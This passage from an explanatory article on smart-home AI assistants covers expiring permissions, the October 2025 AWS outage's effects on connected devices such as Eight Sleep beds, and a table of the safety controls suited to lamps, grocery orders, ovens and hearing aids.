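The directive doesn't cover an oven that was on the market before December, though new assistant software connected to that oven might count as a separate product. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may matter to households that build their own systems.

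### Permissions that run out

A standing permission spares the user repeated questions, but it can stay in force after her reason for giving it is gone. In June 2026, almost half of active Claude Code command-line users had written at least one standing permission by hand, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands.

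If permissions had expiry dates, the woman could let the assistant order groceries without asking her until the end of the month, when it would start asking again. An expiry date could also have ended the remote access to her hob before she connected an assistant to the same account.

People can end up approving renewals without reading them, as they do with other prompts. Twenty permissions that each last 90 days would produce about 80 renewal requests a year. Permissions could instead lapse only after three months without use. The user would not have to renew the ones she relies on, but a bad permission that the assistant uses daily would never lapse. Anthropic instead sets aside the broadest rules whenever its automated check is running.

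Permission to turn off the heat should also last longer than permission to turn it on, so that access doesn't run out at a dangerous moment. If the assistant's access to the oven ends at midnight with a slow roast inside, it must still be able to turn the oven off.

### When the service is down

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, showed what happens to a home when its remote software becomes unavailable. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the disruption lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time to 2:20 p.m. the next day. Two copies of an automatic program were updating the internet address of a major database. One copy was running slowly and applied an outdated set of addresses, which the other copy then deleted because it was old, leaving the database without an address. The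 program couldn't fix the record, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

During an Amazon cloud outage, customers reported on an outage-tracking site that their Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers had stopped working, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). Engadget's *Amazon's AWS outage on October 20 knocked services like Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite* reported that Alexa still could not turn off lights more than ten hours after the fault began. Reddit users said they "had to turn the lights off manually", according to TechRadar (2025), a nuisance, but one they could work around because the switches still worked. TechSpot's *Massive AWS outage takes down dozens of services* (2025) mentions reports of a more serious problem, that even alarms people had already set did not go off.

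Owners of Eight Sleep's smart beds, which heat or cool the sleeper, had fewer alternatives. One wrote that his girlfriend's side had set itself to 110 °F (43 °C) and would not turn down, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025). 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reported that other beds were stuck in a sitting position and that one woman had to unplug hers. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how many beds failed. Makers of connected devices had almost four years' warning, because an Amazon outage in December 2021 had left people without working fridges, robot vacuums and doorbells, according to The Star's *How Amazon outage left smart homes not so smart after all* (2021).

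Eight Sleep began sending out a fallback the day after the outage. The company's *Making the Pod outage-proof* explains that the app can now connect directly to the bed over Bluetooth. The owner can turn the bed on or off, set the temperature, lower the base and silence an alarm, and the app shows that it is in a limited mode. In this mode, the bed doesn't follow its bedtime schedule and the owner can't save a new alarm. The mode starts automatically after five minutes without Wi-Fi, but in a cloud outage the company's staff have to enable it. It also requires a phone with a charged battery.

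A household can test how well it copes without its smart controls by unplugging the router for an evening and trying to cook, heat the flat and go to bed. This would show which devices lack a usable manual control, and give people some practice at operating the rest by hand. It wouldn't reproduce every cloud failure, because a device may behave differently when the Wi-Fi works but the company's servers don't.

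Some outages are permanent. Spotify stopped supporting its Car Thing music player in 2024, and the device no longer works, according to SlashGear's *The Amazon Web Services Outage Even Broke People's Beds*. An oven can last much longer than the company behind its assistant, so the oven's basic functions should never require that company's servers.

### What each device needs

Few devices need all nine controls, and adding unnecessary ones would again lead people to stop reading. Nobody has tested the combinations below as complete sets. They are based on how quickly a mistake does harm, whether the user would notice it and whether she could reverse it.

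| | Needs most | Can usually do without | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Instant undo, a wall switch that works offline, and a night-time limit in a shared bedroom | Plan preview and confirmation | A wrong guess lasts seconds, unless it wakes somebody |
| Grocery order | Spending cap, allergen list, preview of the basket, a delay before sending, a log, and an expiry date on standing orders | An emergency stop | She has time to read the basket, but can't undo an allergic reaction |
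| Oven | Built-in heat limits, one confirmation before heating, a display on the appliance, a stop by voice and touch, a log, short-lived permissions, and controls that work offline | Questions about small details such as the oven light | Harm can begin within minutes, reach other people and be permanent |
| Hearing aid | Output ceiling, a comparison before lasting changes, a visible record of the current program, undo, a log she can show her clinician, a stop by touch with vibration or light, a mute that ends by itself, and a button on the aid | Confirmation of each automatic adjustment | The changes come too fast to approve, and she may not hear that something is wrong |
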